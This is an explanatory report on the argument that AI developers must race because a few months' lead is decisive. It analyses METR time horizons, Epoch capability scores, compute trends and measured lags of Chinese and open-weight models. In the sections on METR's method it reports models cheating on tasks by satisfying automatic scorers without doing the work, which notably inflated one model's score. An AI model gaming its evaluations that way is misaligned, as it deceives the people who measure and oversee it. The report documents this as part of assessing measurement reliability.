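# The race argument in AI development: whether a lead of a few months is decisive and what spending it justifies

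## What is the race argument?

The race argument says that artificial intelligence (AI) should be built as fast as possible, at almost any cost. Its proponents argue that AI improves so quickly that a company or country a few months behind its rivals stands to lose most of what is at stake, perhaps for good. On that view, spending too much on data centres is a smaller mistake than spending too little. Companies make this argument about their competitors, and governments make it about other countries, above all the United States about China.

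Some people at leading AI companies reject the argument's conclusion. In September 2026 Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, wrote that "the idea of racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who understands the stakes. The remark appears in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), an article about developers who fear losing control of the technology if they continue, but also fear falling behind if they slow down.

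### What the money buys

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), a Second Thoughts newsletter essay on the industry in the second quarter of that year, lists only five companies that had spent the billions of dollars a leading model now takes: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

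Their main product is the large language model, a program whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets those numbers. The developer has the model predict the next fragment of text in an enormous collection, checks the prediction, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved it. After a very large number of these corrections, the developer trains the model on problems with checkable answers. This stage, called reinforcement learning, strengthens whatever led to a correct result. Inference is running the trained model. The developer pays most of the cost of training before anyone uses the model, and pays for inference every time anyone, including its own researchers, uses it.

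Compute is the computing power that both activities use. It comes from specialised chips in data centres, mostly descendants of the graphics chips in gaming computers. A common unit is the H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia that cost between $25,000 and $40,000 in early 2026, according to the trade publication R&D World (2026). According to the research group Epoch AI, the largest AI data centre had the computing power of about 100,000 H100s in September 2024 and 1.5 million by November 2026. The compute used to train a frontier language model has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months.

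Developers buy so much compute because of what researchers call scaling laws. When a developer increases a model's size, training data and compute together, the model's prediction error falls along a smooth and fairly predictable curve. The part of the error that training can remove shrinks roughly as a small power of compute, so each tenfold increase in compute cuts that part by about the same fraction. Lower error has tended to bring better writing, coding and reasoning, although no formula predicts when a particular skill will appear. A developer that relies on scale alone must keep multiplying its compute to improve at a steady rate, which is expensive.

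Compute is also useful after training. A model does better on hard problems when it works through them at length before answering, which takes far more compute. A developer with spare chips can run more experiments and more AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) to help with its research. Better algorithms matter too, because they reduce the compute needed for a given result. Second Thoughts estimates that the cost of a fixed level of capability falls about tenfold a year as a result.

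### The argument in five steps

People rarely write the race argument out in full. Laid end to end, its premises and its conclusion are these:

1. AI capability grows exponentially: it multiplies by the same factor in each equal stretch of time.
2. A lag of months is therefore a large gap in capability. (The lag is how long ago the leader had the capability that the follower has now.)
3. The leader takes most of the gains, or keeps the lead for good.
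4. Compute decides who leads.
5. So ordinary returns should not limit spending on compute.

Whether AI capabilities are growing exponentially depends partly on the measure. The most popular measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model completes half the time. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, the evaluation group that developed the measure, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that time horizons on software tasks doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, reached about twelve, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours. Growth is linear on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI reports that the best ECI score has risen by 14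 points a year since the arrival of models that reason at length.

Evidence on the current pace also conflicts. In November 2026 METR concluded that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Later that month Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such trends with figures that OpenAI and Google had published on their own staff's use of AI. The benchmark trends implied that models could complete, 80% of the time, tasks 33 times as long as OpenAI's figures showed and 41 times as long as Google's showed. The two findings are partly compatible, since a model can improve fast and still be poor at messy work. But Naam also found that the length of real tasks at OpenAI grew much more slowly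 between June and October than the trend predicted, which is evidence against a simple exponential, though only from a few months at one company.

The remaining premises need different evidence. If the leader keeps the gains, followers should usually fail to catch up, and customers should stay with the leader even when a follower succeeds. If compute decides who leads, the companies with the most chips should have the best models. The conclusion, unlike the premises, is a recommendation. A company normally builds something when it expects the income to exceed the cost, including what the money could have earned elsewhere. To set that test aside, it needs a reason to think the loss from coming second is too large to compare with any spending on chips.

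### Company against company, country against country

In the commercial version of the race argument, firms compete for customers, revenue and staff. As R&D World puts it, a chief executive who underinvests while rivals do not can fall behind on capacity, talent and customers, so heavy spending looks like the safer personal choice. The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital used a thought experiment to isolate the effect of rivalry in *The Game Theory of AI CapEx*, an essay written before clusters of 100,000 chips had been built. The reader imagines owning the only AI company in the world and knowing that AI will matter as much as the internet. Such an owner would take their time, wait for some revenue, see how the cooling systems performed and choose better sites. Belief in AI explains why someone would build data centres at all, but the hurry comes from Microsoft, Amazon and Google watching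 one another.

A more extreme commercial version of the argument has a bigger prize, artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the mental work people do. *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina*, an essay by the investor dcahn, concludes that only this goal can explain the most aggressive borrowing and building, and that ordinary software sales would not be enough.

The national version of the argument is about security and power rather than the market. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy institute, argues that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power and that democracies have a narrow window in which to pull ahead. Anthropic, a frontier developer, has written that it hopes democracies can secure "a commanding lead by 2028" and so avoid a neck-and-neck race with the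 Chinese Communist Party. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI capable of crippling governments and businesses was close: "not years, it is months" (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). That warning is about how soon a danger will arrive, and it is not evidence of how many months one country is ahead of another.

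The two versions of the argument, one about companies and one about countries, often appear together, but a reason that supports one may not support the other. If OpenAI overtakes Anthropic, Anthropic's investors lose money but the United States loses nothing. A government can also do things that no company can, such as denying a rival the chips it needs. Many people who describe the gap between the countries also have a commercial interest. In November 2025 Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, said that China was going to win the AI race, then said in a statement that China was "nanoseconds behind America". Nolan (2025), reporting both remarks in Fortune, noted that Huang may have a vested interest.

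### Eric Schmidt's rival, six months behind

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, gave a vivid version of the national argument at the TED conference. Video Highlight's *The AI Revolution Is Underhyped* dates the recording to 11 April 2025, and Coconote's *Eric Schmidt's Insights on AI Development* has a transcript. Schmidt cast the interviewer as the good side and himself as the bad side. Both are heading for superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, and the bad side is six months behind. Schmidt said the bad side's position is hopeless because "it is the slope of your improvement that determines everything". In his example, the leader has 1,000 programmers and is creating a million artificial ones, which need only electricity, so its progress accelerates and the follower can never catch up.

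The follower therefore tries to steal the leader's code, and fails. It tries to plant spies, then to tamper with the leader's model, but good security defeats both attempts. Its remaining option is to bomb the leader's data centre. Schmidt said that people were already having such conversations about nuclear-armed opponents, and guessed that the danger was about five years off. He told the story again in June 2025 at a Washington exposition that his own nonprofit runs, according to *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt's AI Expo serves up visions of war* (Goldman, 2025).

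Schmidt attributed the runaway lead to network effects, but that term normally means that a product becomes more useful as more people use it. The mechanism in the story is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help more. The difference matters because the follower is shut out only if the leader's growth rate rises first and stays higher. If both sides improve at the same exponential rate, however fast, the follower stays six months behind.

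In March 2026 Schmidt still said that recursive self-improvement was "not happening yet" (The Singju Post, 2026). Evidence since then gives his premise more support. According to Mowshowitz, METR found in November that AI's own contribution to AI research probably accounts for most of the recent acceleration. That acceleration is still some way from giving anyone a lead that can never be closed.

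Schmidt did not tell the story simply to urge more speed. A month before the TED interview, he had joined Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety in warning that a "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence could backfire (Nolan, 2025, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a 'Manhattan Project'*). A rival that expects to lose for good has a motive to attack, so a larger lead might make the leader less safe. By March 2026, Schmidt wanted the United States to do "whatever it takes" to win. In the same conversation he guessed, using numbers he admitted he had made up, that the world had room for at least ten companies at this scale. That guess is hard to reconcile with a runaway winner, unless the race between countries works quite differently from the race between companies.

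### Where "half as capable" comes from

Schmidt mentions six months in his story but gives no figure for the gap in capability. According to a related rule of thumb, a developer six months behind is roughly half as capable as the leader. The rule seems to have no single author, but it follows if capability doubles every six months. The trend in time horizons up to 2025 was close to that rate, at a little less than two doublings a year.

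In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced its model Kimi-K3, and a debate broke out over whether China had caught up. In the newsletter post *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) used the reasoning of the race argument, though not the phrase, writing that a gap of months matters because "it changes who controls the future". According to the post, time horizons in software engineering were doubling about every four months, and two or three more years of that would bring AI able to do work that takes people months or years. With a four-month doubling time, a model six months behind would be about a third as capable rather than half, though either fraction describes only the length of software tasks, which is one part of capability.

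### How the steps come apart

Someone can accept any one of these premises and reject the next. Even with exponential growth, whether a few months matter depends on the doubling time. If a quantity doubles every ten years, a follower six months behind has 97% of what the leader has.

Leads can also shrink while growth is fast. Researchers change jobs, gossip spreads, and rivals pursue a result once they hear it is possible. Epoch AI gives several cases of a leader's discoveries spilling over to others. In one, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. The chip industry analysts at SemiAnalysis found that open-weight models, whose parameters are free to download, took half as long to catch up in each new generation. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been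 about four months behind the best closed ones, by Epoch AI's measure. If followers can copy this quickly, a large lead today may be worth little in a year.

Second Thoughts traced the strength of OpenAI and Anthropic to a loop in which early success attracts investment, customers and talented staff, which bring more success. Such loops have kept companies ahead in slower industries, and this one would also work if AI improved linearly rather than exponentially.

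The same essay describes companies that had a lot of compute but did not lead. In the spring of 2026, Google had almost as much AI chip capacity as Microsoft and Amazon combined, but still trailed OpenAI and Anthropic. Musk's xAI had built two gigantic data centres in record time and was handing one of them to Anthropic because xAI had no use for it. Between countries, though, *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the real American advantage over China is having about nine times the AI compute, rather than a research lead of a few months. If so, the United States could let its research lead shrink and keep most of its advantage.

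If AI systems took over AI research, several premises of the race argument could hold at once: growth could speed up, a short lead could widen, and chips could stand in for researchers. Much of the disagreement about the argument is about how close AI systems are to doing this.

Even then, the conclusion would not follow automatically, because something can be very valuable without being worth any price. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026) paper on compute, companies should be willing to pay at least double American electricity prices to open a data centre one year sooner. This is an ordinary calculation of returns, and by the same calculation a company should wait if electricity is expensive enough.

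## Does six months behind mean half as capable?

The rule that six months behind means half as capable is arithmetic about exponential growth. Suppose the leader's amount of some quantity doubles every T months. A follower with a lag of L months has what the leader had L months ago, and since then the leader's amount has doubled L/T times. The follower's share of the leader's amount is therefore:

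share = 2^(−L/T)

A follower has exactly half the leader's amount when its lag equals the doubling time. Researchers often publish yearly multiples instead of doubling times, but the same method works. A quantity that grows fivefold a year grows by the square root of five, about 2.24, in six months, so a follower six months behind has 1/2.24 of the leader's amount, or about 45%.

When both sides grow at the same rate, the ratio between them stays constant but the difference grows. Suppose the leader's models can manage ten-hour tasks, the follower's can manage five-hour tasks, and both figures double every six months. A year later, the figures are forty hours and twenty. The follower's figure is still half the leader's, but the gap has grown from five hours to twenty. It is therefore correct to say either that the follower is keeping pace or that it is falling behind, depending on whether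 one compares the ratio or the difference.

The formula also holds only if capability grows smoothly. In practice it jumps when developers release new models, so on any given day a follower may be much closer to the leader, or much further behind, than the formula implies.

### Six months on eight measures

Choosing a doubling time is harder than doing the calculation, because estimates vary. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which uses a larger set of tasks, gives a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The newest figure, from METR's November 2026 update, is about 3.6 months, according to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which cites the news site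 The Information.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that training compute grows fivefold a year, while the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI also estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year.

| Quantity | Rate | A follower six months behind has |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon, 2019 to 2025 | doubles every 7 months | 55% of the leader's |
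| Time horizon, models since 2023 | doubles every 131 days | 38% |
| Time horizon, models since 2024 | doubles every 89 days | 24% |
| Time horizon, November 2026 update | doubles every 3.6 months | 31% |
| Compute for training a frontier model | grows 5-fold a year | 45% |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | grows 2.5-fold a year | 63% |
| Cost of a given benchmark score | falls 13-fold a year | a cost 3.6 times as high |
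| Epoch Capabilities Index | rises 14 points a year | a score about 7 points lower |

These percentages are imprecise. METR's confidence range for the 131-day figure runs from 107 to 161 days, which puts the follower's time horizon between 31% and 46% of the leader's. A later correction moved the estimate to about 129 days, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, but that changes the share by less than a percentage point. The choice of starting year matters more. The follower's share is slightly more than half if the trend starts in 2019 and a quarter if it starts in 2024.

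The row on cost works in the other direction, because cost falls over time. Both developers can get the same result, but the follower has the real handicap of paying $3.60 for what costs the leader $1. With the tenfold yearly fall that Second Thoughts estimated, it would pay about $3.20.

### How METR measures time horizons

Four of the eight rows are time horizons, so the table depends heavily on METR's method, which *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes. METR's test tasks are mostly problems in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, comes with clear instructions and has a result that a computer can score.

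METR first finds out how long each task takes a person. It pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of the tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts (the nth root of the product of n times), which keeps one very slow attempt from dominating the result. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates.

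METR then connects the model to the tools it needs and runs it six times on every task. Reviewers look through suspicious runs for cheating, meaning that the model satisfied the automatic scorer without doing the task as intended. Finally METR fits a curve that links the length of a task to the model's chance of success. In a simple form it is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon and b sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time, so h is called the 50% time horizon. METR uses the same curve to find the 80% time horizon, the shorter task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. The two horizons have grown at very similar rates, so a follower's share of the leader's time horizon is about the same on either measure.

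Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so a two-hour time horizon does not mean that the model works for two hours. The model's chance of success also varies from one two-hour task to another, rather than being 50% on each. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose time horizon was then about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

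The people in the comparison are also new to the project. METR likens them to new hires or freelancers, and someone who already knows the code would often be much faster. An eight-hour time horizon is therefore a weaker achievement than doing an experienced employee's day of work.

### What the newest measurements can bear

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results on 20 November. It added tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones, and more open-ended work, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review. The exponential trend continued. Models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, Faisal reports.

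The models did much worse on work that calls for judgment. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A doubling time measured on checkable tasks may not apply to this kind of work, and the formula can't be used without a doubling time.

METR needed the new tasks because the old set had too few hard ones left. Only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those 31. Only five tasks in the set were meant to take 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder, and METR calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Near that limit, the results depend heavily on choices in the analysis. When METR (2026) fixed a mistake in its curve fitting in March 2026, the time horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%.

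How cheating is scored can make a much bigger difference. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours when the model's cheating attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours when they counted as successes. Depending on the rule, the same model could look well behind its rivals or far ahead of them.

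The doubling time is more certain than any single model's time horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. A plausible systematic error in those timings could change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. This supports the half-as-capable rule, which depends only on the doubling time and the lag. If the error changes every model's time horizon by the same factor, it cancels out in the ratio of the follower's time horizon to the leader's. ErnestScribbler could not rule out one remaining bias. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, the doubling time could also be wrong.

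Comparing two particular models is less reliable. METR's confidence range for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes, so a rival with a central estimate of 160 minutes, half of Opus 4.5's 320, would fall just below that range.

Some doublings of the time horizon may also be bigger steps in capability than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 models without requiring that difficulty rise steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. So how hard it is for a follower with half the leader's time horizon to reach the leader's level may depend on how long their horizons are.

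### Half the compute is not half the performance

A developer six months behind the trend in training compute uses about 45% as much as the leader, which is close to half. But compute is an input, and a model's capability is far from proportional to it. The gap in spending is also smaller than the gap in compute. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year, more slowly than compute, because each dollar buys more computing power over time. A developer six months behind on that trend has spent about 53% as much as the leader on its largest training run.

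Scaling laws give a rough estimate of the effect of the missing compute. If the removable part of a model's prediction error is proportional to C^(−a), where C is compute and a is a small number, then halving C multiplies that part by 2^a. If a is 0.05, the removable error rises by 3.5%, and if a is 0.15, it rises by 11%. It would double only if a were 1. Every doubling of compute would then halve the removable error, and AI progress would be far cheaper than it has been.

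A model with a few per cent more error could still be noticeably worse, because the error only measures how well it guesses the next fragment of text. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, compares this error to reaction time in people. Reaction time has some connection with intelligence, and it has a true zero, so one person can be twice as fast as another, but that doesn't make them twice as clever.

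Capability also depends on technique, which compute doesn't measure. A follower that has not learned the leader's newer techniques gets less from each chip, so 45% of the compute could yield less capability than the scaling law suggests. If the follower has copied those techniques, it may do better than expected from its compute.

### A score with no zero

The Epoch Capabilities Index cannot confirm or refute the claim that six months behind means half as capable, because of how Epoch AI builds it, though it seems the obvious place to check a claim about general capability.

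Each model m gets a capability C_m, and each benchmark b gets a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b, which sets how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. The expected score is:

score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. With a slope of 1, a model two units above the difficulty scores 88%, and a model one unit below it scores 27%. Epoch AI works backwards from all the scores it has to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that fit them best. This lets it compare models that never took the same test, as long as other models link the two tests.

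The formula uses only the differences between capabilities (C) and difficulties (D). Adding 1,000 to every C and every D would not change any predicted score, so the data don't determine where zero is, and Epoch AI has to choose the scale. It set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Lewis, GPT-5's score was originally 2.7 and changed only because Epoch AI changed the scale.

At 14 points a year, six months of progress is 7 points. Seven points below GPT-5's score of 150 is 143, about where Epoch AI places Claude Opus 4. The ratio of these scores doesn't tell us how capable one model is relative to the other, because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. The ratio is now 95%, but if Epoch AI had subtracted 136 from every score, the two models would have 7 and 14 points, and the ratio would be 50%. Temperatures in Celsius also have an arbitrary zero, which is why 2°C is not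 twice as hot as 1°C.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes an 8-point difference as comparable to the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which gives an idea of the size of a seven-point, six-month gap. Seven points is also within the uncertainty about some single models, since Epoch AI's range for GPT-5.2 runs from 149 to 157. The gap that a given lag produces may be widening. If the whole frontier moved at the doubled pace that Mowshowitz reports for Anthropic, a six-month lag would be about 14 points.

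Even the points may not all be the same size. Lewis objects that their spacing comes from the formula's S-shaped curve, which Epoch AI chose by convention, and that other curves could fit the data just as well. People also write benchmarks to tell current models apart. Models that do not reason at length have gained only 6 points a year, and Lewis suspects that part of the speed-up since reasoning models arrived comes from the newer tests.

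### One trend, two pictures

Lewis argues that the straight line of the ECI and the exponential curve of the time horizon show essentially the same trend on different vertical axes. The time horizon doubles each time the ECI rises by a certain number of points, somewhere between three and five on the trends above.

The same thing happens in METR's own data. A model's time horizon roughly doubles with each additional six percentage points or so of METR's tasks that it completes. If the leader solves 70% of the tasks, a follower with half its time horizon might therefore solve 64%. Both descriptions are accurate, but comparing time horizons makes the follower seem much further behind.

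Lewis thinks it odd to treat the time horizon as capability itself. If an hour of time horizon were a unit of capability, the gain from Claude Opus 4.5 (about five hours) to Opus 4.6 (about twelve) would exceed all previous progress in AI.

The objection is strong if the time horizon is meant to measure intelligence, but weaker if it only measures how much work one can hand over at once. Employers pay for time, and depending on the work, a system that can handle a twelve-hour job may save them far more supervision than the first system that could handle a five-hour one did.

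### When a weaker model is nearly as useful

METR's curve makes it possible to see what half the time horizon would mean in practice. Suppose the leader's time horizon is ten hours, the follower's is five, and b is 1. (Real curves vary in steepness, so the numbers are only an illustration.)

| Length of task | Leader succeeds | Follower succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 91% | 83% |
| 10 hours | 50% | 33% |
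| 100 hours | 9% | 5% |

On short tasks, the follower's model is nearly as good as the leader's. Its success rate drops to close to half the leader's only on tasks so long that both models usually fail. A company that uses AI for one-hour jobs and has staff check the results would lose little by buying the follower's model.

Now suppose the company wants ten one-hour jobs done in a row, with nobody checking the work, and a single failure ruins the whole sequence. If failures are independent, the leader's model completes all ten 39% of the time and the follower's model 16%. The follower's model is now less than half as useful, even though the models and the jobs are the same as before.

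Some tasks require a minimum level of reliability. Lewis gives the example of an autopilot, which may be useless without the last fraction of a per cent of reliability. Scientific discovery may be the opposite, since a model that rarely succeeds could still be transformative. A six-month lag could make a developer's model worthless as an autopilot but barely reduce its value to a laboratory that can test a thousand of its ideas and discard most of them.

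Price matters too. Suppose a job is worth $100 to a customer, and the leader's model does it for $1 and the follower's for $3.60. The customer gains $99 with the leader's model and $96.40 with the follower's. But if both models are on sale, the customer has no reason to pay the higher price, so the follower must sell at a loss or find buyers the leader doesn't serve. The follower's income can therefore collapse even though its model is nearly as useful, and a measure of capability alone would not show this.

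These figures assume that the benchmark trend carries over to real work, which is doubtful. By Naam's reconstruction, the best model's time horizon on 1 September 2026 was 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes, which is based on its own staff's use of AI. If that factor were constant, it would not change the follower's share of the leader's time horizon, because both horizons would be divided by 133. Slower growth would raise the share, and Naam also found slower growth inside OpenAI. If the time horizon on real work doubled every year, for instance, a follower six months behind would have 71% of the leader's.

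METR found similar exponential trends in other domains, though with very different absolute time horizons, which suggests that the doubling times may carry over. But it also found that models perform substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when a program scores it. Part of the apparent gain from a newer model may therefore vanish once someone has to use the result.

### Half of what?

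A developer six months behind the leader is at roughly half the leader's level in training compute (45%) and in the length of self-contained, checkable software tasks its models can complete at a given success rate. For task length, half fits the trend from 2019 to 2025, but at the rates METR has measured since 2023, the follower's models manage tasks between about a quarter and two-fifths as long, so a third would now be a better rule of thumb.

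No available scale of general capability has a zero point, so "half as capable" has no fixed meaning. A model six months behind is not reliably half as useful either. It may do nearly everything a customer needs, or it may fail at the one task the customer is paying for. Anyone who argues that a six-month lag would be ruinous therefore has to specify which tasks are at stake and how their value changes when a model succeeds at them somewhat less often.

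## How far behind are the followers, and do they catch up?

By most measurements from 2026, the best Chinese and open-weight models are four to eight months behind the best American closed ones. The gap has widened and narrowed since 2023 but has not closed. The leading Chinese and open-weight models are largely the same ones, because Chinese developers publish the parameters of nearly all their leading models.

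The longest record comes from Epoch AI, which measured how far Chinese models lagged behind American ones from 2023 to December 2025. For each day, it took the best Chinese model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index and found the last date on which the best American model had scored no higher, treating scores within a point of each other as equal. The lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It reached 14 months because OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and no Chinese model beat it until May 2024.

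Epoch AI used a more lenient method to compare open-weight with closed models from January to May 2026. It counted an open model as level with an older closed one unless the closed one was better by a statistically significant margin. The average lag was four months, or 8 points. It was six months when Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score outright. In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated a lag of three months.

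Governments measure the gap too. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on software, science, mathematics, abstract reasoning and hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The newest figures, in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, cover hacking and a test of reasoning about photos of IKEA furniture assembly.

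| Followers | Measured on | Date | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models | ECI | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models | ECI | January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five domains | April 2026 | 8 months | CAISI |
| Open-weight models | Hacking | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Kimi-K3 | ECI, preliminary | July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months | scaling01 |
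| Kimi-K3 | Artificial Analysis index | July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 months | scaling01 |
| Open-weight models | Furniture assembly | September 2026 | 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models | Hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

### Why the estimates differ

Much of the spread in estimates of the lag comes from the choice of tests. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek selected for its own report, V4 Pro matched American models that were about two months old. CAISI, which fixed its list of tests in advance and included some that are not public, found that V4 Pro performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. Both results can be right because the gap varies by test. On one school mathematics contest, V4 Pro scored 97% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%, but on a private test of rewriting programs in another language, they scored 44% and 78%. The longer lag is probably more accurate,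 since developers can train for public tests.

Kimi-K3's results were equally uneven. When it appeared in July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that a lead of six to 12 months might have disappeared. A week later, the British and American institutes published their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi-K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the leading American models completed 28.5. It also tried to exploit 41 flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser, but never gained the ability to run arbitrary code. The leading models did so in 20 cases on average.

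News reports often give the gap in per cent instead of months. Bloomberg Intelligence's figure for June 2026 was 6%, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October it was around 3%, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). A percentage gap in test scores can shrink just because the leaders are near the maximum score. Converting the gap to months requires knowing how fast the scores are rising.

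American companies are closer to one another than the Chinese companies are to them. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI's best model had the highest ECI score of any model on general sale. By Epoch AI's scores, the best models from Google and Anthropic were about three months behind the frontier, and Meta's was nearly four months behind. But since April, Anthropic had offered a stronger model, Mythos Preview, to selected partners only. scaling01 estimates its score at 161, against 159 for OpenAI's best. If that estimate is right, Anthropic was actually in the lead.

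### Looking back and looking ahead

The lag is a backward-looking gap: it measures how long ago the leader had what the follower has now. One can also ask how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level, which is the forward-looking gap. Suppose the leader is d points ahead, and that the leader gains a points a year and the follower c points:

backward-looking gap = d / a

forward-looking gap = d / c

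The gap between a leader and a follower can be measured as the time since the leader was at the follower's current level, or as the time the follower needs to reach the leader's current level. The two are equal if both improve at the same rate. If the leader is 7 points ahead and gains 14 points a year, it was at the follower's current level six months ago. But if the follower gains only 10.5 points a year, it needs eight months to reach the leader's current level, and the leader will have improved further by then.

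Real models improve in jumps, so the two figures can differ by much more. Looking backward, scaling01 estimated that Kimi-K3 was about five months behind, because its score fell between those of American models from February and March. Looking forward, the trend for Chinese models as a group would reach Mythos Preview's level in March 2027, 11 months after its launch, while Moonshot's own steeper trend would reach it after 8.6 months. These forecasts depend on the trends staying linear and on an estimated score for Mythos Preview.

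Adding Mythos Preview to the data did not change Kimi-K3's backward-looking gap, because Kimi-K3 still matched the same older American models. Most published lags share this serious weakness. If a leader suddenly pulled far ahead, the backward-looking gap would not change at first, and would then grow by a month every month until the follower released a better model.

SemiAnalysis measured forward-looking gaps after the fact by timing how long open-weight models took to reach particular models. They took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview. In the next generation, models built to work as agents, they took 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5 and six to pass GPT-5.2. Open-weight models therefore caught up faster, but only to the first models of each generation. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI), passed GPT-5.2 in June 2026, the same month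 that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that on the Artificial Analysis index, GLM-5.2 was level with an American model 3.4 months older but nine points below Fable 5.

Release dates distort both gaps, because companies finish models well before releasing them. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it, and the equivalent delay for Mythos and Fable was about 114 days. If the leader holds a model back for four months and the follower for one, comparing release dates makes the lag look three months shorter than it is. The leader can use its model for its own research before releasing it.

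### How followers keep up

Ideas spread to rivals through gossip and job moves, and news that a method works can be enough to prompt rivals to copy it. After OpenAI released o1, several developers built reasoning models within months, some with several times less training compute. Some researchers have left OpenAI for the French company Mistral. But Epoch AI points out that people and ideas move in both directions, and leaders can read an open-weight developer's papers too.

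Followers can also learn directly from the leader's product, through distillation. The follower sends the leader's model many questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The follower can gain a skill this way without working out how the leader created it. When DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into one with 32 billion parameters, the smaller model scored 73% on a hard mathematics contest, against R1's 80%. A version with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 29%, so the follower still needs a fairly large model of its own.

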